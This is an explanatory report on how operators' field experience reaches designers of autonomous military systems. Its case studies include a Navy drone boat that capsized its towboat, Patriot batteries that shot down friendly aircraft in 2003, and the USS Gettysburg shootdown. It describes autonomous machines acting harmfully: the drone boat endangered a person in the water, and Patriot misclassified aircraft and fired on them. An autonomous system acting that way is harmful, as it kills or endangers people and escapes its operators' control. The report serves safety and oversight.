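# How operators' experience in the field reaches the designers of autonomous military systems

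## What a feedback channel is and who takes part

Armed forces use many machines that do part of their job without a person steering them, such as supply trucks that follow a lead vehicle, munitions that search for a target, and boats that avoid obstacles on their own. The soldiers, sailors and aircrew who operate these machines see faults and surprises that tests missed. A feedback channel is a regular way for them to report that experience to the designers and get an answer. "Designer" here means anyone who can change the system, including the manufacturer's engineers, government software teams and the officials who set requirements. A soldier who complains to a visiting engineer has given feedback, but this is only a channel if other soldiers can also report problems and expect a reply.

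The number of such machines is growing. In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tried out autonomous trucks, drone swarms and robotic breaching equipment for getting through a defended obstacle. Soldiers and companies collected feedback for later designs, as Oliverio reported in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). On 1 October the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of a command for autonomous systems. The Army wants several kinds of these systems in service by fiscal year 2028.

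### From the event to the answer

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone lurched forward. Its autonomy software, which steers it without a person, should have stayed off until the boats were well out to sea. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces Katrina Manson's account of what followed, from her book *Project Maven*. In autonomy mode the drone had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was roped to the towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swung back and forth across the towboat's bow until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. For reasons that remain unclear, the drone then turned back towards the captain. A second towboat blocked its path while a third rescued him or her. The captain had seen the fault before anyone else but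 had no way to take control of the drone.

Turning an event like this into a better boat takes six steps. Somebody records what happened, somebody collects the record with others like it, and engineers or investigators diagnose the cause. Designers then change something, testers retest the result, and somebody tells the operators what came of it.

This incident was easy to record because a capsized boat and a rescue call are hard to overlook. The Navy could give the time, about 3:28 p.m., and the sequence of events, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. It also held a safety stand-down, a pause to review safety, with everyone in the exercise, which gave it an early chance to collect what different people had seen. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, leaves much less evidence, so the record depends on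 an operator making the effort to create one.

Accounts of the cause differ. The Navy's preliminary finding was that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on, and its spokespeople did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a human or a technical malfunction had produced the command. Manson reports that the safety investigation traced it to an operator on the dock who had disabled the lock on autonomy mode by mistake. Jeans, in a Reuters report of August 2025, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed a mixture of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's systems and the separate autonomy software. These accounts can all be true, but they call for different repairs, since a guard against accidental commands would not fix communication between the boat and the software. Operator error seems the more likely trigger, because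 Manson's account is later and more specific, while Jeans's source was anonymous and was describing two accidents at once. It is still unclear whether software made things worse.

Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. The Navy added safety procedures, and rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. Neither Manson nor the Navy describes a retest. Within weeks, a boat made by BlackSea ran over a stalled one made by its rival Saronic. Navy operators were still trying to diagnose a software problem in the stalled boat, according to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California*. That was a different failure, so it doesn't show that the June repairs were bad. Outsiders had to wait a year to find the June event in a public register, the AI Incident Database,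 whose *Incident 1561* (2026) rests on a single press report.

The Army's Expedient Leader Follower programme, in which soldiers drove a lead truck and driverless trucks copied its route, is a more complete example, though it dealt with a much smaller problem. Each month the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, ran a training mission of three to five days and then gave the developers its feedback. The soldiers asked for grid lines in the camera view they used for remote driving, and the developers responded by adding them ninety days later, according to Army Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021). Engineers ran "shake-out" tests on new software before soldiers got the vehicles, as Thomas describes in *New Autonomous Technologies at Camp Grayling Greatly Reduce Risks* (2021).

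The request was an easy one, and the developers were expecting to hear from these soldiers every month. The feedback channel worked, but it did not save the programme. The Army wound down its own development of the trucks in 2023 and turned to commercial driving kits, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down 'leader-follower' robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023).

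### The parties and what they stand to lose

The operator knows what the machine did and what else was happening at the time, including the weather, the orders and the last button pressed. Much of this appears in no log, but it is one person's view. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) tells designers to interview at least three to five experienced people in every role, so a system with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. The operator's reward for reporting is a safer machine, usually later and often for somebody else. Reporting takes time straight away and is sometimes embarrassing, as it would have been at the dock in California, where a full report would have included the reporter's own mistake.

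The unit (the company, squadron or crew that holds the equipment) can see patterns that no single operator can. The 41st had 60 of the Army's 80 leader-follower trucks, enough to tell a fault in one truck from a fault in the design. But giving feedback takes time from the unit's other work.

The programme office is the military office that buys the system, manages its contract and decides which changes are worth paying for. Its staff know what the manufacturer promised and how much money is left. Operators' reports help them hold the manufacturer to the contract but can also cause serious delays. When the towboat capsized, Replicator, the Pentagon programme behind the test, was less than two months from its deadline for delivering thousands of drones. Jeans reported that the Navy's office for buying drone boats was under review after a series of setbacks and might close. Staff under such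 pressure have some reasons to want bad news kept quiet, although they also have good reasons to want it early.

Manufacturers know how a system works inside, but no single company knew all of the drone boats' workings. BlackSea built the hulls, and L3Harris and Anduril each supplied autonomy software, so the hull maker and a software supplier could both miss a fault in the messages between their products. The companies also had money at stake. After the second accident, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth close to $20 million, according to two of Jeans's sources. L3Harris stressed that the operator who caused the June accident was not its employee.

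An earlier exercise, in May 2025, shows more clearly how much a company and its users can disagree. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's software when the boats rejected their inputs and sat idle, and crews spent the night towing them in. In the routine follow-up report, four sailors accused the company of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected at once. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes this from a *Wall Street Journal* article of November 2025, which also gives the Navy's view that the exercise was handled safely. Anduril says publicly that setbacks are part of development. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* relays the company's example of an Altius drone that flew two days after engineers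 found and fixed a software fault. Both accounts may well be accurate, since they concern different machines. A company can repair faults quickly and still have good reason to call them "iteration" rather than a "safety violation".

Testers know how a system behaves under conditions they control and can repeat. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the 416th Flight Test Squadron at Edwards Air Force Base in California tested a collision-avoidance system for the F-16 fighter and later tested repairs for problems found in the field. A field report shows testers which conditions the test plan left out, but it also gives them more work and reminds them that someone missed a fault.

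Safety investigators look for causes, and their value depends on their independence from the other participants. Britain's Defence Safety Authority convened an inquiry in November 2015 after the crash of a Watchkeeper, a British Army drone that takes off and lands automatically. Under the terms of reference in Defence Safety Authority (2016), the panel had to establish the cause and any contributory or aggravating factors. Defence Safety Authority (2019) records that investigators in a later Watchkeeper inquiry were ordered to pause and take advice if a conflict of interest arose between the inquiry and the authority that had convened it. This independence had some effect. After two more crashes in 2017, the authority's former head criticised both the manufacturer, Thales, and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and for making too little use of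 data, Janes reported. Inquiries like these start only after a crash, so someone else has to deal with near misses.

### Automation, autonomy and supervisory control

Automation usually means behaviour that is fixed in advance and predictable, and autonomy means behaviour that is less so (Puscas, 2022, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The F-16's collision-avoidance system is an example of automation. Its computer continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain profile, and when the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. Thuloweit describes a trainee who passed out during a manoeuvre and woke after the system had begun the recovery.

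An autonomous system carries out a task without further human input once a person has activated it, so calling a system autonomous means little without naming the task. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* gives the example of the Harpy, a munition that flies a search pattern over an area, looks for a class of target such as enemy radars, and dives into one that fits. People still choose the area and the class. A Swedish drone that picked and struck its own target likewise relied on a map drawn by a human, as Amir reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

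Under supervisory control, a machine acts while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Warships, for example, carry close-in guns such as the Phalanx as a last defence against missiles. Operators set limits for the speed and angle of an incoming object and activate the gun. It then searches, tracks and fires by itself while they watch, and they can disable it. The Phalanx dates from the 1970s and uses no AI, but it meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. "Autonomous" refers to what the gun does, so the term applies even though the crew has supervisory control.

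It is hard to monitor a machine that is nearly always right, and people tend to accept its output without enough checking. Researchers call this automation bias, and it matters a great deal in systems as automated as the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. It also weakens a feedback channel, because operators can't report errors they don't notice. Too little trust limits feedback too, since pilots who switch a feature off can't report how it performs. Partly for this reason, the US Air Force set up a four-year study of its F-16 pilots to document their experience and concerns as they emerged (U.S. Air Force, *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*). In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) used interviews to follow the pilots' trust in the system over its first year.

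### Why testing before fielding is incomplete

Every machine is eventually used in conditions that its testers didn't try. This is a bigger problem for autonomous military systems, partly because so much of what they do depends on their surroundings. For example, a rule to keep 80 metres away from everything is normally sensible at sea, but when a vessel is on a tow rope, the same rule can put someone in the water even if it works as designed. Schraagen cites a warning from the researcher Woods that modern simulation and prototyping tools make it easy to demonstrate almost anything if the conditions are ideal enough.

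Learned models add another difficulty, because engineers train them on examples instead of writing out their rules, and nobody can list everything a model has picked up. Testers might check a model on thousands of pictures of trucks and still not know whether it will recognise one under netting in the snow. Schraagen quotes another scholar, Lindsay, who argues that AI needs plentiful data and stable judgements, and that war destroys both. This argument is more convincing as a warning about peacetime tests than as a verdict on whether AI can work in war. There it goes too far, since Schraagen's own chapter cites reports of Ukrainian drones that identify and attack targets independently. Some systems also continue to learn once they are in use, so the version in the field is no longer quite the one that passed testing.

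The enemy also adapts. A drone that navigates by satellite signals can pass every test and then fail when the enemy starts jamming those signals. Reuters reported in November 2025, from interviews with more than a dozen people, that some of Anduril's drones had fallen short of the company's claims of battlefield readiness in tests and in combat, including in Ukraine. More testing beforehand would help with some of these problems, but it can't help with a countermeasure that doesn't exist yet, which is one reason some Ukrainian units talk to manufacturers directly.

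### What a report can change

A report can lead to a change in the software, the interface, the division of work, or the training and procedures. Several of these changes could often address the same event, but they differ in cost and in how much they leave to the operator.

A software change alters what the machine does. One of Anduril's Ghost-X drones went into a brief spin during a practice run. The company says it found the cause and validated a fix, and that soldiers then flew the aircraft successfully. Only people with access to the code can make software changes, and they have to retest afterward because a fix can break something elsewhere. An interface change alters what operators see and what they can press, such as the grid lines at Fort Polk or the mode display on the drone boats.

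The division of work determines which tasks the operator does and which the machine does. In the convoys, the trucks followed autonomously, and a human took over to get round an obstacle or out of an ambush. If drivers had reported always taking over at the same sort of obstacle, designers could have enabled the trucks to pass it or assigned that stretch to a human from the start. The division was stricter for weapons at Fort Bragg, where a counter-drone turret needed a human's authorisation to engage.

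Changes to training and procedure alter how people use the machine without altering the machine. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes a team at Fort Polk that gathered data on the trucks to work out how the Army's motor transport manual would have to change and whether soldiers needed new kinds of training. Such changes are usually the cheapest, so it is tempting to use them even for faults they don't suit. A rule telling dock crews to double-check their commands would have relied on nobody ever making a mistake again, while the physical button requires less of them.

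Much of the evidence about feedback comes from systems that people pilot remotely or that automate only part of a job. The Fort Polk trucks could not stop at a stop sign by themselves, the F-16 has a pilot on board, and Ukraine's sea drones were mostly remote-controlled when Jeans wrote about them. Much of this evidence should still apply to more autonomous systems. Puscas notes that users often can't tell an automated system from an autonomous one and may face very similar problems with both. An unclear mode display is equally confusing on either, and a company's fear of losing its contract doesn't depend on how autonomous its system is. But operators of more autonomous systems may see less of what happens. A remote pilot who sends a command and sees the wrong response already knows part of what went wrong. An operator who launches a munition that picks its own target may learn only where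 it came down, and a useful report then depends on the data the munition sent back before it hit.

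## The Patriot missile system: known faults that went unfixed

The Army's Patriot air-defence system was among the first weapons that could pick out a target and fire at it without a person's approval, so the record of what its operators and testers noticed goes back a long way. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units made nine engagements against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, and three airmen died. Parts of the Army had known about the underlying faults for more than ten years.

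A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van, where operators watch radar tracks on screens. The computer classifies each track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and sends a radio query to check whether it is friendly. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and a person must approve the shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless a person stops it, so the operator has only supervisory control.

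### Automatic mode, from 1984 to 1992

Engineers adapted the logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the logic had come from, and he reports the answer in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In a nuclear war, the Army could tolerate a high risk of mistakes, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly among the targets and the computer is much more likely to confuse the two.

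Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found that Patriot's logic was too "brittle" for this job, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded the system in January 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software, partly because it might be needed in some Cold War situations. It also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

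The Army began using Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left operators too little time to work through each step. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war, though critics soon disputed how many Scuds it had hit. There were also anecdotes about "close calls", in which the system had misidentified a track and put a friendly aircraft at risk. The Army did not act on these warnings, which had come without loss of life. Anecdotes usually come without track data or a count of the flights that went well, so even a willing engineer could have done little with them.

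Hawley gave his own warning in 1992, while working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss, Texas, home of the Army's air-defence school. He had read the research on how people supervise automated machines and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using automatic mode. He tried without success to persuade the people who developed the system and its training, then made his case in a paper. The project ended late that year and Hawley moved to other work. The paper was not published until 2005. Nobody had a duty to answer it, so Hawley had no feedback channel.

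The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites official guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default. This reversed the 1984 rule, although nobody had fixed the fault that prompted it.

### What the tests found and where the findings went

Hawley's complaint in 1992 rested on general research and might have seemed speculative. The Army's own operational tests, in which soldiers use a system under realistic conditions, were harder to dismiss. A series of them showed the computer putting tracks in the wrong class. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, followed what became of these results by going back through two decades of assessments and test reports. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for making equipment suit the soldiers who use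 it.)

Designers upgraded the software several times without fully correcting the misclassifications. They kept looking for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence and better ways of recognising targets. They assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, and nobody tested whether operators could. To catch them, operators needed to know which mistakes to expect, but their training, tactics and units' standing procedures never covered this. Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

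The human-factors specialists who might have objected focused mostly on controls, displays and symbols in their early assessments, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. They kept these methods as the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it. Questionnaires are a weak way of finding this kind of fault, because operators who have never heard that the computer confuses aircraft with missiles have no reason to mention it. Test results did show signs of trouble, but officials tended to dismiss them as isolated training issues that somebody could fix later, and in most cases nobody fixed them.

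Calling a fault a "training issue" did a lot of damage because nobody was then required to respond to it. When a test found a fault in the equipment, the programme office had to produce what the Army called a "get well" plan before it could release the system, and an independent evaluator checked its progress. When a test found a fault in training, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible for schools and units. These commands did not have to acknowledge the problem, let alone fix it, and the evaluator believed it had no authority to make them. Hawley was describing the rules as he found them after a test in 2006, so they are only indirect evidence about the 1990s, but they are consistent with what happened then.

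The friend-or-foe system failed differently. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, and in 2003 the encrypted version, Mode 4, performed very poorly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, wrote that this was "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had shown the same thing. Its task force was "puzzled" that the problem never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. One likely reason is that the equipment is spread across aircraft, ships and ground batteries belonging to several services and countries, so each programme office was responsible for only part of the problem. More reports would probably not have helped, because many people already knew about it.

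Much of this history depends on Hawley, who has an obvious interest in showing that he was right, but other investigators support the main points. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" in Patriot training, and the Defense Science Board and a British inquiry both found that crews had learned to trust the software. Hawley concedes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will occur much better than when or how often. An official in 1992 could reasonably have asked how large the risk was, and nobody had a good estimate.

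### Two shootdowns and a workaround

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The operators' screens had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for such missiles covered many models from around the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known missile threat from Iraq.

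The operators queried the aircraft and got no reply, most likely because its transponder had lost power, a failure that the cockpit might not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The British inquiry says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. If the operators had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to fire early. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

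Automatic mode alone does not explain this. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Human approval does little good if operators have been taught to approve and have no source of information besides the system.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. Patriot had no convenient setting for this, so they had batteries keep the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

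This arrangement was weak because "ready" still sounded like preparation. When radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and Hawley explains that the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, but when its own seeker switched on, it picked up a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

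An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, and he seems right, at least about where the main fault lay. Because of the workaround, an ordinary order could also launch a missile, and the person giving the order could easily lose track of that. The workaround was also feedback for the designers, because operators who disable their own launchers need a control the system lacks.

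The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Permission could easily come too late to stop a ballistic missile. The restriction therefore more or less removed Patriot from the war, though luckily there were no more missiles to shoot down.

### Why a small error rate was too high

Patriot's operators could reasonably think that the computer was usually right. But if real missiles are rare enough, a computer can classify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong about most of the objects it classifies as missiles.

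In about 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is roughly 4,600 friendly flights for each missile; the Defense Science Board gives the ratio as 4,000 to one. At the Board's ratio, if the computer recognised every real missile but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would produce four false alarms for each genuine one. Only one in five of the missile symbols an operator saw would be a real missile, even though the computer had classified 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly.

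More generally, if there are R friendly flights per missile and the computer misclassifies a share e of them, the chance that an alarm is real is 1 / (1 + R × e). With R at 4,000, this gives:

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms per real missile | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 40,000 | 0.1 | 91% |

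These error rates are illustrative, and Patriot's true rate is not public. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but the misclassification rate must have been higher if crews or changing flight paths kept some errors from ending in a launch. The number of opportunities for error is also hard to define, because several of the roughly 60 batteries might see the same flight. The Defense Science Board therefore counted possible observations in the millions. The F/A-18 fits this calculation less well than the Tornado, because its shootdown resulted from a false track and not simply from a misclassified aircraft.

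The calculation shows how hard it is to test for this kind of safety. To be 95 per cent confident that an error occurs less than once in 20,000 flights, testers would need about 60,000 flights without an error, which is more than the coalition flew in the war. But it takes far fewer flights to show that a system is not safe enough. If a test with a few hundred friendly tracks produces one or two misclassifications, the rate is probably much too high for a crowded sky, unless the testers picked unusually difficult tracks. The results of the Army's tests should therefore have caused more alarm than they did.

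It also helps explain why experience misled the crews. The British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. People who train mainly on missile attacks learn that a missile symbol means a missile. That is true in the exercise, and it would be true in a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft flying, when Hawley accepts that automatic fire may be necessary. But the same computer, with the same error rate, can be dangerous in a war where there are many friendly aircraft and few missiles.

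### What the Army changed after 2003

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. They recommended redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers actually made the firing decisions, and making crews much more expert. Hawley also passed on the 1992 paper. One of the investigators told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

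The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. It called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted a repaired friend-or-foe system, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air-defence units, because a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

One proposal to address this isolation was a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, similar to a warship's combat information centre. It would take over the decision to fire from the existing chain, in which two people in a van conducted the engagement. The Army still had to find out whether a larger team would understand the situation better and could do so in the few seconds available.

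The Army tried the centre in 2006, in a test of new software meant to correct many of the faults from 2003. Hawley, whose team took part as evaluators, reports that friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, so nobody could cleanly separate the software's failings from the crews'. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more skill than even that standard provided. There was still enormous pressure to approve the software and fix the problems later, and the request for a conditional release mostly left out the human performance problems.

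The workaround had a better outcome, because designers eventually built it into the system. Some units had routinely left their launchers on standby, and designers added a control for this purpose, called Weapon Safe, only after two shootdowns. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (*Armed Forces Journal*, 2011).

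Training changed much less. Hawley's team and the air-defence school ran a demonstration course in which soldiers from a Patriot unit practised difficult cases under expert instructors, with good results. Units could then get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the new way of teaching. As with the tests before the war, the parts of the solution that could be bought went ahead while the rest stalled. After a later operational test, the Pentagon's chief tester again concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

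By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions, and crews were training on incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still changed jobs before they became really proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in software tests, especially when events departed from the script.

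### Controls and crews in 2026

Patriot still has an automatic mode, but the Army no longer uses it because of past friendly-fire incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). The report describes a control station that typically has three operators. In semi-automatic mode, the computer still classifies and queries tracks by itself, but a person makes the final decision. After more than forty years, the Army has returned to roughly the rule it started with. The rule depends on the Army's willingness to keep it during a heavy missile attack, which the Army did not do in 1991.

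In June 2026 the Army announced that it would merge the jobs of Patriot fire-control operator and launcher operator into a single specialty from October (Small Wars Journal, *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense*, 2026). This might give units more people who can fill a seat in the control station, but each of them might get less practice there, which would worsen the problem Hawley has complained about most.

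The Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that lets units share data from many sensors, is a more promising remedy for the isolation of the Patriot battery in 2003. The U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* describes it as already in service. IBCS also gives operators a more direct way to reach designers. Skelley (2025), in *Center supports battle command system from lab to field*, reports that experts from the government's software centre will work inside the units that use it. An operator who sees a strange track could then describe it to somebody who knows the code, though it is too early to tell how well this works.

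The friendly-fire losses of 2026 do not appear to have been caused by Patriot systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that investigators suspected a Kuwaiti fighter of shooting down three American F-15Es in March. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft brought down an F-16 in December.

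### The Navy's experience with Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from warships and can also identify and fire on targets by itself. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy has long preferred that people make the decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify a track. They can switch on automatic functions separately for querying aircraft, assigning identities, removing false tracks and firing, which gives them finer control than Patriot's operators had. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might well be malfunctioning, when the Army was becoming more confident in Patriot.

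In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. The Navy then spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions. According to Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, the Navy learned that good decisions depend on understanding the situation, that this requires deep expertise, and that crews must practise as teams on problems that routine drills don't cover. The Army could have applied these lessons before 2003.

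Even so, the Navy later had a failure similar to the Patriot's. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also blamed the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

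The Gettysburg's friend-or-foe system and the data link that shares aircraft positions had failed repeatedly for weeks, but the strike group left the friend-or-foe faults largely unaddressed, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts. Crew members did not properly report the failures up the chain of command. On the night of the shootdown, those on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe system was down. The Navy discovered only afterward that the problem affected many other ships, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. This response was much faster than the response to Patriot's faults, but it also came only after a missile had been fired.

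The aircrew did not see the response as fast. The pilot who ejected wrote an account for squadron mates, and it ended up on social media. Investigators said it leaked because the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be doing anything to stop the same thing from happening again.

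## What to record in the field

Engineers could have done little with the anecdotes about Patriot's early "close calls". A more useful record combines what the operator saw, what the machine logged and how much the unit used the system. Soldiers have to write their part while tired and busy, so that part has to be short.

### Events worth reporting

Failures are the most obvious events to report. With autonomous systems, it is more useful to define failure broadly, as any case in which the machine did not do what its task required, even if nothing broke. A narrow definition would exclude the drone boat that capsized its towboat, because the drone boat was following its own rules.

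An intervention is when an operator overrides, corrects or takes over from the machine. Logs capture control inputs, so interventions are easy to count, but a count means little without the reasons. The drivers at Fort Polk took over to get round obstacles, as the Army had planned, but another driver might take over out of impatience. Software can also intervene. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes "runtime assurance", in which simpler software monitors the autonomy and can steer the machine to a safe state. The operator may not notice, but designers should count these interventions too, because the autonomy was about to do something unsafe.

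Near misses are worth reporting because they can expose the same faults as accidents before anyone gets hurt. Surprising behaviour is a broader category that includes surprises that turned out well. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test teams to document unexpected or emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises from the interaction of simpler parts. A surprise may come from a fault in the machine or from an operator's wrong idea of how it works. Designers need to hear about both, since the second may call for a clearer display or better training.

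The easiest event to miss is an operator's decision to switch off or avoid a function, because nothing visibly goes wrong. If every unit disables automatic obstacle avoidance, that function will have no recorded failures. The Patriot crews who kept their launchers on standby were also avoiding a function. Logs can record the setting on every mission, but somebody still has to ask the crew why they chose it.

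### A minimum record

Consider an invented event. A tracked robot carries water along a forest track. It follows a planned route and avoids obstacles by itself, while an operator on foot supervises it with a tablet and can stop it. In a cloud of dust the robot halts, then reverses towards a soldier. The operator's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why designers need it |
|---|---|---|
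| Machine and time | Robot 7, 12 May, 14:07 | To find the matching log |
| Software version | Navigation 4.2, obstacle model 3.0 | An update may have caused the fault or already fixed it |
| Mode | Autonomous route-following, operator supervising | To know who or what was in control |
| Task | Carry 300 kg of water 3 km to a platoon | Load and purpose affect what counts as correct |
| Environment | Dry track, thick dust from a truck, low sun | To recreate the conditions in a test |
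| Interference | Satellite navigation jammed since about 13:30 | To separate enemy action from a fault |
| What the machine did | Stopped for five seconds, then reversed 3 metres without warning | To compare with the log |
| What the operator expected | That it would wait or ask for help | To reveal a wrong design or a misunderstanding |
| What the operator did | Pressed stop | To show whether the machine would have stopped by itself |
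| Outcome | Near miss: robot stopped 2 metres from a soldier | To judge how urgent the problem is |
| Exposure | 14 km in autonomous mode that day, four dust clouds | To turn events into a rate |

The record needs separate version numbers for the learned model and the rest of the software because engineers can retrain the model without changing the rest. The system's mode matters most when control is passing between person and machine. The Department of Defense's guidebook cites a safety analysis of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The analysis, done before the aircraft's flight tests, found that some procedures for handing over control were ambiguous.

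Details of the environment can seem trivial to the person recording them. The same guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle whose vision model has learned to stop for a certain shade of red instead of stop signs. Its driver could reasonably report "stopped for no reason", but "stopped beside a red tarpaulin" would probably save the engineers weeks. Operators must also be able to answer "unknown" when asked about interference, because they often can't tell jamming from a broken receiver.

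Before watching any replay, operators should write down what they had expected to happen. People who know how an event ended tend to misremember what they thought beforehand, and watching a replay makes this worse.

Exposure is the field people are most likely to leave out, and the right unit for it depends on the fault. One reversal in 14 kilometres sounds tolerable, but it happened in one of the four dust clouds the robot met. One event is not enough to establish either rate, but the second figure shows engineers which conditions they should test.

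Eleven fields are a lot for a tired soldier to fill in, but software can record the time, versions, mode and distance. The operator can then spend a few minutes on the fields that only a person can complete.

### What logs show and what people know

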